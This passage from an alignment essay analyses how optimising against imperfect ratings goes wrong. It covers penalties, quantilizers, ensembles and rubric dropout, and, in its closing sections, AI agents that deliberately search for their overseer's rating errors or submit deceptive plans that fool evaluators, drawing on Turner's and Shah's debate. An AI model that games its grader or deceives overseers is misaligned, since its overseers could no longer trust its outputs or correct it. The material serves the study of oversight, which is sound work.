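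The proposals had already been filtered, however. For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals, and an AI grader kept the highest-rated one in every group of four. An AI agent then chose three of the remaining 20, partly for their similarity to proposals by human researchers. Selecting proposals by rating weakens the correlation between rating and quality among those that remain, so any judge that rates proposals similarly to the grader will do worse on these than on unfiltered ones. This may partly explain the low scores, particularly the 45% scored by Opus 4.6. The filtering also makes the result more relevant to a laboratory that has already filtered its plans once and wants to filter them again with a similar model.

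A larger problem is that TASTE compares ratings with each other rather than with true quality, and experts can agree and still be wrong. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used published results instead. They described two methods for the same problem and asked experts and models which had performed better. Experts in language processing were right 48.9% of the time. A model fine-tuned on earlier results reached 64.4% on the same questions, while models without that training did no better than guessing.

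Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) came closest to measuring the residual of a research plan. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either an expert or a language model. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The AI's ideas had scored higher than the experts' before execution, but their scores fell further on every measure afterward, which removed the lead.

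Selection probably contributed to that fall. The AI's ideas were picked from thousands of candidates ranked by a model, whereas each expert had written only one. The optimizer's curse alone would make the AI's ideas more disappointing than the experts'. Language models are also good at making a mediocre idea sound exciting, which is the other likely cause, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

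Researchers have tried other stand-ins for quality. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) scored results directly. A model designed experiments on a fixed problem, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model chose what to try next. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time for experiments, although the confidence interval for its advantage runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times. So a model can do well at research when it can use experiments to correct its mistakes along the way, even though models of the same generation still struggle to judge a proposal from its text alone.

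### Is checking a plan easier than making one?

Several proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on people recognising good alignment research that they could not have produced. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, defended the idea that they can in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). His main evidence is that verifying a result takes far less work than finding it in practically every field of research, and he sees little reason for alignment to be an exception.

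Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, gave more examples in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Spectators can see who is winning a game they could not play, buyers can compare phones they could not build, and a reviewer can assess in hours a paper that took months to write. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Leike planned to make evaluation easier still by having AI systems point out flaws for the human evaluator to confirm.

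In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the claim that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. The familiar examples from computer science come from a class of problems that theorists defined by how easily solutions can be checked, so they aren't evidence about problems outside that class. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, but no method can decide for every program whether it halts. Similarly, an engineer may find it easier to write secure software than to certify that a stranger's software is secure.

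Wentworth's best-known example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose, which blows indoor air out of the window and so draws warm air in through gaps in the house. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds I Learned From Air Conditioner Ratings On Amazon* (2022), Wentworth points out that these machines still get excellent reviews, because buyers feel the cold air at the vent and never measure the warm air coming in elsewhere. Christiano replied that the loss of efficiency was smaller than Wentworth supposed, and the two argued at length about how much smaller. Whatever the size of the loss, more reviews from the same kind of buyer would not have revealed it.

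In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth argues that the danger in alignment is less a scheming AI than one that produces plausible work with a flaw that neither it nor its overseers notice. Critiques from a similar model would not help much, because it would tend to miss the same flaw.

Much of this dispute is about different quantities. Christiano and Leike argue that checking work takes less effort than producing it, which is usually true. Wentworth is concerned about errors that an evaluator would not find with any reasonable effort. Checking can take little effort and be accurate for nearly all plans while a few bad ones still pass, and a strong search for highly rated plans will select those few. This problem doesn't arise in a one-off review of a colleague's paper, so experience of peer review is a poor guide to selecting from a million plans.

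The experiments give some support to each side. Experts agreed 53% of the time on a first reading, which suggests that evaluation is hard, and the results on executed ideas suggest that even the judgments they agree on can be misleading. But the researchers in TASTE spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including an hour of discussion for every fifteen proposals, and the discussion helped. A laboratory choosing its main project could spend weeks, run pilot experiments and bring in critics. Nobody has measured how much that would narrow the gap between rating and true quality for the plans a strong search would rank highest.

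One way to avoid the dispute is to automate only the research that a benchmark can score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten measurable faults, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and also held up on tests the agents had not optimised for. Chen and colleagues chose these tasks partly because Bowkis and colleagues (2026) had argued, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, that an automated researcher is most dangerous where flawed human judgment lets its mistakes through. Problems such as overseeing an AI more capable than its overseers have no such benchmark, so someone still has to read the plan and judge it.

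## Limiting how hard the rating is optimised

An overseer who cannot remove the errors from a rating can still limit how far a search exploits them. The overseer can restrict how far selection moves from the starting distribution, how large the search is, or how much influence any one rater or criterion has. Each limit relies on a different assumption about the residual X and gives little protection when that assumption is false.

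### KL penalties

A KL penalty discourages a generator from moving far from its starting distribution. Developers who use one hope that the ratings are accurate for outputs like those the reward model learned from, so that a generator that stays close will not find the large errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely if the ratings have a heavy upper tail. In that case, for any average rating, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some distribution reaches that rating within that divergence.

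To construct one, pick a very high rating t and shift probability until plans rated above t have a total probability of c/t. Every such plan is rated more than t, so the average rating rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t)·log( (c/t) / P(U > t) ).

With a heavy tail, log(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks to zero as t rises. If the tail were exponential, the logarithm would grow in proportion to t, and the penalty would settle at a fixed amount.

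Suppose that P(U > t) = t⁻³ and c = 10. With t = 10,000, the construction raises the probability of plans rated above t from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. Those plans have an average rating of 1.5t, so the overall average rating rises by about 15. The divergence is only 0.02 nats, about a tenth of the divergence from picking the higher-rated of two plans. With t = 1,000,000, the rating gain is the same and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats.

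Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality has a light upper tail, average quality cannot rise as the divergence goes to zero. It could even fall if the few plans with enormous ratings were harmful enough. Neither theorem assumes error and quality are independent. The result also applies to language models, because a generator that writes one token at a time can reproduce any reweighting of complete texts.

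The theorem shows that such generators exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, the rating and the divergence would more likely grow together, which might still improve quality. They are more worried about developers who adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a target. Training can then raise the average rating by making rare exploits more extreme, and offset the divergence this adds by lowering the quality of ordinary outputs. This argument comes from a toy model with three adjustable quantities, so it is a conjecture about real training.

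When errors are independent and light-tailed, by contrast, they cancel out under reweighting, so average quality grows without limit as the penalty goes to zero, provided quality has no upper limit.

That theorem requires a slightly stronger assumption than the one stated, which counts exponential tails as light. If the errors have a tail like e^(−x), the average of e^(λU) becomes infinite once λ reaches 1, and no optimal distribution exists for weaker penalties. If quality is normally distributed with variance 1, average quality can approach 1 but not exceed it, which is the same limit it approaches under a rising threshold with such errors. Tails lighter than any exponential, such as normal ones, avoid the problem.

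If the errors depend on quality, a KL penalty guarantees nothing by itself, and its strength has to be right. In the example with one deceptive plan in a hundred, quality peaks when λ is about 1.17, and any weaker penalty makes the selected plans worse. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on KL divergence that can serve as a guide. It is log(pM) for M comparisons, where p is the share of responses relevant to a prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the limit is 12.6 nats, enough for a best-of-n search through about 800,000 plans. With p = 0.001, it is 5.7 nats, enough for about 800. Since p is a stylised parameter that developers cannot read off a dataset, the formula is more useful for judging how the limit should grow with the number of comparisons than for setting its value.

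### Limiting the chi-squared divergence

Because the KL divergence is logarithmic, a plan that becomes a billion times likelier adds only about 21 times its probability. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio of probabilities itself:

χ²(q‖p) = E_p[(q/p − 1)²] = E_q[q/p] − 1.

In the heavy-tailed construction with t = 10,000, the KL divergence is 0.02 but the χ² divergence is about a million. If the rating has a finite variance, the χ² divergence grows without limit as t rises, so a cap on χ² rules the construction out.

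Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from this divergence and one other number, the correlation r between rating and quality in the starting distribution. Rescale both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there, and call them u and v. Let e = u − r·v, which is the part of the rating that quality does not account for. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 − 2r² + r², or 1 − r². After selection,

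E_q[u] = r·E_q[v] + E_q[e].

Because e averages zero before selection, E_q[e] equals E_p[(q/p − 1)·e]. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the root-mean-squares, which here are √χ² and √(1 − r²). Therefore

r·E_q[v] ≥ E_q[u] − √((1 − r²)·χ²).

Dividing by r gives the theorem as Laidlaw and colleagues state it. It holds whenever r is positive and the variances are finite, without further assumptions about tails or independence.

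For best-of-n, q/p is n·uⁿ⁻¹ at percentile u. The average of its square is n²/(2n − 1), which makes the divergence

χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

Suppose r = 0.9 and the ratings are normally distributed. With n = 10 plans, χ² is 4.26 and the penalty term is 0.90. The winner's rating averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the theorem guarantees that its quality averages at least (1.54 − 0.90)/0.9 = 0.71 standard deviations above the mean. If quality and rating were jointly normal, the gain would be 1.39 standard deviations. With n = 100, the penalty term is 3.06, which exceeds the winner's average rating of 2.51, so the theorem no longer guarantees any gain. The guaranteed gain is largest at nine or ten plans and disappears before 60.

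The penalty grows roughly like √(n/2), while the highest of n normally distributed ratings grows only like √(2 log n). To guarantee any gain from picking the best-rated plan, the correlation would have to be about 0.99 for 1,000 plans and 0.99998 for a million.

The bound is loose for normal errors but can be almost exact for worse ones. The earlier case of deceptive plans, where the correlation is 0.84, is an example. Many of those plans share a rating, which makes χ² smaller than the formula gives, so the table uses the divergence of the actual mix.

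| Plans compared | Actual χ² | Gain in quality over a random plan | Gain the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 24 | 4.84 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The bound stops guaranteeing a gain exactly when the search becomes worse than a random choice. But to use it, the overseer needs to know the correlation, which is below 1 here only because of the deceptive plans. A random sample of 100 plans has a 37% chance of containing none of them. In that case, the overseer would measure a perfect correlation, set the penalty to zero and conclude that any amount of selection was safe.

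Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five simulated tasks. In one, self-driving cars earned a reward for the average speed of traffic, and without a penalty they learned to block a motorway on-ramp so that the cars already on the motorway could go faster. The table gives the median true reward over five runs of each task, at the best penalty strength the researchers tried.

| Task | Starting behaviour | No penalty | Best KL penalty | Best χ² penalty |
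|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Adding a penalty made far more difference than the choice of penalty. The χ² penalty did better in four tasks and worse in one, and for the chatbot the difference between the two penalties was within the variation between runs. The χ² penalty also worked over a wider range of strengths, which may matter more in practice, because a developer without the true reward cannot search for the best strength.

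The results also depended on what the penalty measured. For the insulin task, penalising changes in the doses chosen at each moment did not improve on the starting behaviour, because the effects of slightly smaller doses accumulate and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The penalties that worked compared the situations the system reached as well as its actions. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot's single answer or a one-off choice of plan, but not for an agent that acts over many steps.

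A χ² limit also restricts good outcomes. If excellent plans make up a millionth of the starting distribution, a generator that always produced an excellent plan would have a χ² divergence of about a million from that distribution. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the starting generator is already fairly good.

### Stopping at the peak

A laboratory with some true scores can estimate where quality peaks and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues do this with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of outputs with both ratings and true scores, converts the ratings to percentiles, and finds the n at which the derivative of expected quality is zero:

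∫₀¹ Q(u)·(1 + n·log u)·uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune fixes n and finds the λ at which true quality and the rating's percentile have zero covariance. This calibration is needed only once for a given generator and reward model. HedgeTune assumes nothing about the distribution of the errors, but it assumes a single peak. If the calibration curve turns more than once, the zero-covariance equation can have several solutions, and the algorithm may return the wrong one. Computing expected quality at every n the sample supports avoids this problem.

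In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relationship between rating and true score among the top 5%. From about n = 50 onward, soft best-of-n with the tuned λ produced a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n did. The researchers also trained small reward models on up to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, and used each model to rate 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When optimising the rating harder first raised the true score and then lowered it, tuning λ found the peak. When it lowered the true score from the start, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the rating.

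Gui and colleagues use a simpler rule on the 65 pairs of task and reward model described earlier. They split each pair's data in half. If the four highest-rated responses are worse than average on one half, they cap n at the value that worked best there. Otherwise, they leave n at 32. They use the other half to check whether the cap helped.

Across all 65 pairs, the cap raised the share of correct responses by 0.85 percentage points over best-of-32. On the six pairs where top-rated responses were worse than average, the gain was 9.2 points. A version of soft best-of-n that uses only ranks gained 0.68 points across all pairs and 9.2 points on those six, so a hard cap has no clear advantage over gentler selection.

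Given one half that clearly benefited from a cap and one that did not, the check on the top four ranks them correctly 98% of the time, and ordinary ranking accuracy does so 97% of the time. The spread of the highest ratings, which requires no true scores, does so only 36% of the time, worse than guessing. However, only nine of the 130 halves clearly benefited, and eight of those were in programming.

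Neither method can show that a larger search is safe. Suppose two calibration curves are identical except in the top fraction δ of ratings. Gui and colleagues prove that expected quality under best-of-n then differs between them by at most

(range of quality)·(1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ).

If δ is one in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 plans has a 90% chance of containing no plan from that region, but a search through 100,000 plans is almost certain to pick one. Any curve that rises across a finite sample could therefore turn down just beyond it, so Gui and colleagues advise never extrapolating a rising curve past the sample size.

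If the overseer checks N random plans and finds none deceptive, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in N plans are deceptive. For a search of n plans to have at most a 5% chance of including a deceptive one, that rate must be below about 1 in 20n, so the overseer needs to check about 60n plans. Far fewer checks are needed if the laboratory runs the whole search about 60 times and checks only the winners. If all 60 are sound, the search's failure rate is probably below 5%. The laboratory still has to generate and rate 60n plans, but it needs only 60 true scores. For research plans, that could still mean carrying out 60 projects.

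### Choosing at random among highly rated plans

An overseer who cannot get true scores can still limit how much more harm results than if the generator acted unaided. Jessica Taylor proposed such a limit in a workshop paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced in *New paper* (2015). The motivating example is an AI that is told to win money on the stock market and pursues this without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative to a maximiser, the quantilizer, ranks the plans in a starting distribution and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

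Its guarantee follows directly from this rule. Selection makes a plan in the top fraction 1/q times as likely and excludes all the others, so no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Let c(x) be the harm that plan x does, which is never negative. Then

E_q[c] ≤ (1/q)·E₀[c].

A quantilizer that picks at random from the top-rated tenth of a generator's plans causes at most ten times the expected harm of picking at random from all of them. This holds whatever the distribution of the rating errors and however they relate to quality, even if the generator's worst plans always get the highest ratings.

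Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee, since it makes no plan more than n times as likely. But the quantilizer has the highest average rating of any selection method with the same limit. If ratings are normally distributed, a plan the quantilizer picks at random from the top tenth is rated 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on average, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten plans. With a quantilizer, the laboratory can also generate more candidates without increasing the selection pressure, as long as q stays fixed.

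In the example with one deceptive plan in a hundred, a random choice from the top 50.5% is deceptive about 2% of the time and good otherwise. Average quality is 1.90, higher than best-of-n's peak of 1.70. With q = 0.1, a tenth of the choices are deceptive and average quality is 1.5. The expected harm from deceptive plans is then 0.3, exactly ten times its starting value of 0.03. This reaches the bound, so no tighter bound holds in general. With q = 0.02, half the choices are deceptive and average quality is −0.5.

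The quantilizer assumes that plans drawn at random from the starting distribution do little harm on average, rather than assuming anything about the rating's errors. This is reasonable if the plans resemble what competent people would write, but doubtful if they come from an untrusted generator. If rare disasters make the average harm enormous, the bound is too loose to be useful. The overseer must also choose q, and an exceptional plan may be so rare that the quantilizer is unlikely to select it unless q is tiny.

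The guarantee weakens further when harm depends on a sequence of choices. If an agent makes ten choices and picks from the top tenth each time, a given combination of choices can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. A harm that happens only if all ten choices go wrong could rise from negligible to common, even though each choice stayed within its limit.

### Combining several raters

Averaging several raters reduces only the errors that they do not share. If each rater's error has variance b, and any two raters' errors have correlation c, then the average of m raters has an error variance of

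b·(c + (1 − c)/m).

Adding raters shrinks the second term but not the first. In the earlier normal example, where rating and quality had an overall correlation of 0.8, the top-rated of 1,000 plans had an average quality of 2.59, against 3.24 for a perfect rating. If the raters' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, averaging four raters raises the average quality from 2.59 to 2.79, and averaging infinitely many raises it only to 2.86.

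Another option is to use the lowest score that any rater gives, so that a plan has to score well with all of them. If each deceptive plan fools each of four raters independently with probability one half, only one deceptive plan in 16 fools all four. The share of plans that can still win by deception falls from 1% to about 0.06%, though a search through several thousand plans would usually find such a plan. If the raters learned from the same comparisons and are all fooled by the same plans, taking the lowest score doesn't help. Using the lowest score also penalises good plans that one rater fails to understand.

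Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward models that share training data, a base model or instructions to human labellers can easily make the same errors, and disagreement between the models reveals only the errors they don't share.

### Pessimism that adapts to the ratings

A selector can also be pessimistic with a single rater, by giving very high ratings less weight. Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed such a method, and *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compares it with best-of-n. The method uses a χ² penalty, which makes a plan's weight grow linearly with its rating, whereas a KL penalty makes it grow exponentially. With linear weights on a scale from 0 to 1, the selector is at most twice as likely to choose a plan rated 1 as a plan rated 0.5, however many plans it draws. This limit makes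 the method hard to exploit, but it also means that extra candidates soon stop helping.

Best-of-Tails chooses between the two kinds of weight for each prompt. Its weight for a plan rated U is

[1 + (α − 1)·U/λ]^(1/(α − 1)),

which approaches the exponential e^(U/λ) as α goes to 1 and is linear at α = 2. (Here a smaller λ means stronger selection.) The method sets α by how crowded the ratings are near the top of the scale. It measures how far each of the highest-rated responses falls short of the maximum, and averages the logarithm of how much smaller that shortfall is than the shortfall of the next response below the group. The result, κ, is large when many responses are close to the maximum, and then

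α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is a constant.

Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, by which they mean many ratings near a fixed maximum, not the rare extreme errors that the term describes elsewhere. They argue that when many responses are near the top, pushing for a slightly higher rating gains little and exposes the selector to more error, whereas only aggressive selection will find high ratings when they are rare. The underlying analysis uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again to bound the damage from errors by √(1 + χ²) times the errors' root-mean-square size in the starting distribution.

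The experiments tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with three generators, four reward models and up to 1,024 responses per prompt. As the number of responses grew, the accuracy of best-of-n often peaked and then declined, while that of the pessimistic method levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic method and avoided most of the decline seen with best-of-n. The pattern was similar on a set of general requests, where a model supplied the true score.

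The results are encouraging, but we cannot tell from the distribution of ratings whether the ratings are right. Suppose we replaced every deceptive plan in the earlier example with an excellent one that deserved its rating of 3. The distribution would be the same, so Best-of-Tails would optimise the rating equally hard in both cases. Gui and colleagues' finding that the spread of top ratings predicts failures worse than chance is consistent with this, although their measure is not κ and they could not test Best-of-Tails on their data.

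The method's settings add to this doubt. In the main experiments, κ₀ is the median of κ across prompts, so half the prompts get an α of 1.5 or more however reliable the reward model is. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula for α is a heuristic and that estimates of κ are noisy with fewer than about 50 responses.

### Changing the criteria during training

Another option during training is to change the rating from step to step. Yang and colleagues remove a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, a method they call rubric dropout, to discourage the templates that appeared in their rubric experiments. They score all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

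On average, this barely changes what training rewards. If each criterion is dropped with probability f, an answer's expected advantage over the others is the same as before, multiplied by 1 − f. Dropout adds noise instead, with a variance of

f(1 − f)·Σ w²δ²,

where w is a criterion's weight and δ is how far the answer's mark on it differs from the group's average. The noise is greatest for answers whose advantage comes from one heavily weighted criterion, and smallest for answers that are slightly better on many. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of narrow tricks, but they offer it as an intuition and not as an established mechanism.

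The benefits came after the peak, as these gold scores for the model with 8 billion parameters show:

| Subject and dropout | Peak | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have preserved far more quality than continuing with dropout, but a laboratory can do that only if it has a gold score to monitor. Dropout requires neither a gold score nor extra calls to the judge.

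The share of criteria dropped matters, since in the medical runs dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it concentrated training on the criteria the generator was learning to exploit.

Criteria that duplicate each other weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, the requirement is dropped entirely only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit. This raised the gold score further in both subjects and at all three model sizes. Most settings had only one training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

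Dropout can correct only errors that are specific to particular criteria. If a judge is too lenient on every criterion when an answer sounds confident, that answer keeps its advantage whichever criteria are dropped. Late in training, the cheap judge's score on medical questions was 38 points above the gold score with half the criteria dropped, compared with 40 points without dropout.

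## Aiming at the rating and aiming at the goal

Best-of-n finds an overseer's errors by accident, and so does training, which reinforces whatever happens to score well. An AI that can plan might instead search for highly rated plans on purpose, using what it knows about the overseer. An error too rare to appear in any random sample can then determine which plan is selected every time.

### Searching for errors on purpose

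Suppose a plan has 20 features, each equally likely to be present or absent, and one particular combination leads the overseer to give an extremely high rating. A random draw produces that combination about once in a million tries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). If each correct feature raises the rating a little, a searcher that changes one feature at a time and keeps the improvements finds the combination with 21 ratings. Kwa and colleagues' token search reached text that a chat model would almost never write in a similar way. An agent that understands why the overseer reacts this way can write the plan without asking for any ratings.

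The earlier results assume that selection leaves the generator's mix of good and bad plans at each rating unchanged. The calibration curve can predict the results of a search only under that assumption, and a purposeful searcher breaks it. Among the plans that would earn a rating of 9, such a searcher proposes the ones it finds easiest to construct, and deceiving the overseer may be much easier than deserving the rating. Auditing ordinary plans is then of little use for judging the plans the overseer will receive. The guarantee for independent errors also no longer holds, because errors that are independent in random draws may not be independent in plans that a searcher builds. Quantilizers have a similar weakness, since they need a starting distribution of mostly harmless plans.

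*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, considers proposals in which helper models train or check a main AI system. It rates the main system's ability to exploit the helper separately from its incentive to do so. For reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, it rates the ability as medium and both the incentive and the overall risk as high. This assessment rests on a forecast that the worst-case reliability of AI models will keep lagging behind their average performance. The forecast is consistent with the case of the AI judges that accepted a lone colon as a solution.

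An "incentive" could mean that training rewards exploitation, or that the trained system itself aims for high ratings. The second is a case of adversarial Goodhart, and developers can design a system to have this aim.

### Turner's argument against grader-optimization

*Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Alex Turner and Garrett Baker, 2022) argues that developers should not try to build an AI that aims for high ratings. It criticizes a common design in which an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" evaluates them. Turner calls it grader-optimization when the actor's main or only aim is to increase the grader's output.

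Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds. They build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will yield, and an actor that looks for plans with high predictions. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The actor wants the grader to predict many diamonds, and has no separate interest in diamonds.
2. The grader makes mistakes, so it predicts many diamonds for some plans that would yield few.
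3. Some of these mistaken predictions are higher than the prediction for any plan that would really yield many diamonds.
4. A capable enough actor, searching a wide enough range of plans, finds one of the plans that fool the grader.
5. The actor prefers that plan to every honest one, and becomes more likely to find such plans as it grows more capable.

The opening premise describes what happens if the developers succeed. Researchers often divide the problem into outer alignment, which here means finding a good grader, and inner alignment, which means getting the actor to pursue what the grader measures. An actor can be perfectly inner-aligned in this sense without caring about diamonds.

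To support the claims about mistakes, Turner imagines a very strong grader: a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years studying each plan. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and human minds have weaknesses, so some long plan would probably impair the evaluators and cause them to give it an enormous rating. The grader could also be a purely hypothetical judgment, such as what Albert Einstein would conclude after thinking about the plan for a while, so the actor need not tamper with any physical device.

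Turner estimates about a 95% chance that developers will fail to train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about a 90% chance even if the grader is somewhat smarter. To Turner, the problem seems equally hard for simple tasks, such as planting flowers or moving a strawberry, which suggests that the difficulty doesn't come from the complexity of human values. The researcher Evan Hubinger gave one exception, a grader that gives 1 to a single fully specified plan and 0 to every other plan. An actor can't exploit this grader, but its developers must already know the plan they want.

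The third and fourth premises are the most open to doubt. A mistaken rating does no harm if an honest plan still scores higher, or if this actor cannot find the mistake. A cap on ratings could also make honest and deceptive plans tie, although Turner expects many bad plans would reach the cap too. The argument is therefore strongest for an actor that is highly capable, searches almost without limit and faces a grader that nobody updates.

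### Using an evaluation as evidence

Turner contrasts this actor with an agent that wants diamonds and uses evaluations to help find them. Suppose an ordinary plan is reliably predicted to yield 1,000 diamonds and another is predicted to yield 20,000, but 999 out of 1,000 plans with predictions that high are flukes or tricks that yield nothing. The second plan is then worth 20 diamonds on average, so an agent that wants diamonds chooses the first. An agent that wants high predictions chooses the second.

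The diamond-seeking agent shrinks the rating, as Smith and Winkler recommend. The other agent aims at the rating U itself, so it has no reason to shrink it, and the residual X is an error only from the developers' point of view.

Turner gives the example of two schoolchildren, one who cares about doing what his mother would evaluate as working hard and one who cares about working hard. At first they behave alike. Then the first child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans more favourably if they involve spending time near the teacher. As the child grows cleverer, he finds stranger flaws in her judgment, and eventually learns that some pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would earn a rating of ten million. The second child has no reason to exploit these flaws, because scribbling on a blackboard is not hard work.

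A reader of Turner's essay added that an agent searching through every plan and picking the highest-rated one considers what each plan would do, but not what would happen if it generated plans this way. If it considered this, it could foresee that an exhaustive search would return a plan that fools its own evaluation, and an agent that wanted diamonds would choose another method. Turner expects capable agents with many different goals to become cautious in this way, because fooling themselves gets them less of what they want.

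### What an agent wants and how it was trained

Training an agent on ratings shapes its behaviour but doesn't necessarily give it the goal of getting high ratings, or any goal. Suppose people train a simulated robot to do a backflip by rating its attempts. The finished controller may contain only a procedure for doing a backflip, and nothing that represents the people or their ratings.

Turner's criticism is therefore about the trained agent's motives. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner calls attempts to align an agent to a robust grading scheme "doomed", but claims that developers could plausibly train good agents without a robust grader. To train an agent that wants diamonds, for example, Turner proposes rewarding a pretrained model when it collects them, so that it comes to want them before it is clever enough to exploit the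 reward. Turner acknowledges that this proposal leaves open questions.

| Arrangement | How the overseer's errors come into play | When this can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n on random plans | A plan with a large error turns up by chance | During each search |
| Training on ratings, with an agent that wants something else | Training reinforces behaviour that the overseer overrates | During training, though the habits remain |
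| An agent that wants high ratings | The agent looks for the errors itself | Whenever it plans |

The distinction doesn't make flawed ratings safe for training. If the robot's raters see it from only one angle, they may reinforce a movement that merely looks like a backflip from there. The experiments on language models also don't show what goals the models have, because training on users' approval can make a model flatter people whether or not it aims to win their approval.

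### Is a goal easier to get right than a grader?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that a grader-optimizer might trick its grader but disputed that developers should therefore build something else. Shah argued that any plan for aligning a powerful AI uses information from people about what is good to influence the AI's actions. If this process goes slightly wrong, the AI selects strongly for something slightly different. A grader-optimizer might then fool its evaluator, while an agent with goals of its own might have the wrong goals.

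Shah's example is an "almost-value-child", who was meant to value hard work but instead values doing challenging things. This child enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. The mother doesn't get what she wanted, even though nobody has fooled an evaluator.

Turner replied that goals don't need to be perfect in the way a grader does. A grader has to accurately rate any plan the actor can think of. On Turner's account, a person's love of sweets consists of thousands of small influences on decisions, such as a tendency to reach for a sweet on seeing one. Someone who lost a few of these would still love sweets. The influences also direct the person's planning, so the person doesn't look for flaws in them when planning.

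Shah answered that missing pieces were never the main worry. An overseer training a diamond-making AI might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI for producing it. The AI could then acquire a drive to produce pictures, or a more general liking for pretty, transparent rocks that later leads it to fill the universe with clear quartz. In that case the mistaken goal directs the search, and a more capable AI pursues it more effectively.

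This is a good answer to the claim that small errors in a goal are harmless. Losing one of many similar influences is a small error that favours the claim, much like the random mistakes that averaging removes. Consistently rewarding the wrong thing is a shared error, which averaging doesn't remove, and developers could easily make it. But it doesn't follow that the two designs are equally risky. An agent whose goal is quartz has no particular reason to make that goal worse by the developers' standards, while an agent whose goal is high ratings looks for the developers' mistakes for as long as it plans.

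Shah also thought Turner had assumed a weak grader. A grader can hardly tell what a plan is for if it sees only the finished plan, such as an instruction to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, but it has a much better chance if it sees all the reasoning behind the plan. The grader could also reject any plan to search for its errors, or to make the actor more intelligent without improving the grader. Developers would need similar oversight to instil the right goal during training, so Shah thought the two designs shared most of their difficulties. One advantage of a grader-optimizer is that the overseer can keep deciding what to want. An overseer unsure whether diamonds or sapphires are better can give the highest rating to a plan that helps decide between them.

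At one point Turner summarised the disagreement by estimating both their views:

| Task | Agent that wants high ratings | Agent that wants the goal itself |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the agent the intended aim | Turner: very, very hard; Shah: hard | Turner: moderate to hard; Shah: hard |
| Getting good results once it has that aim | Turner: extremely hard; Shah: very hard | Turner: hard; Shah: hard |

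Shah thought that it was still unclear which design was better, and that training with a strong grader was reasonable whichever kind of agent it produced.

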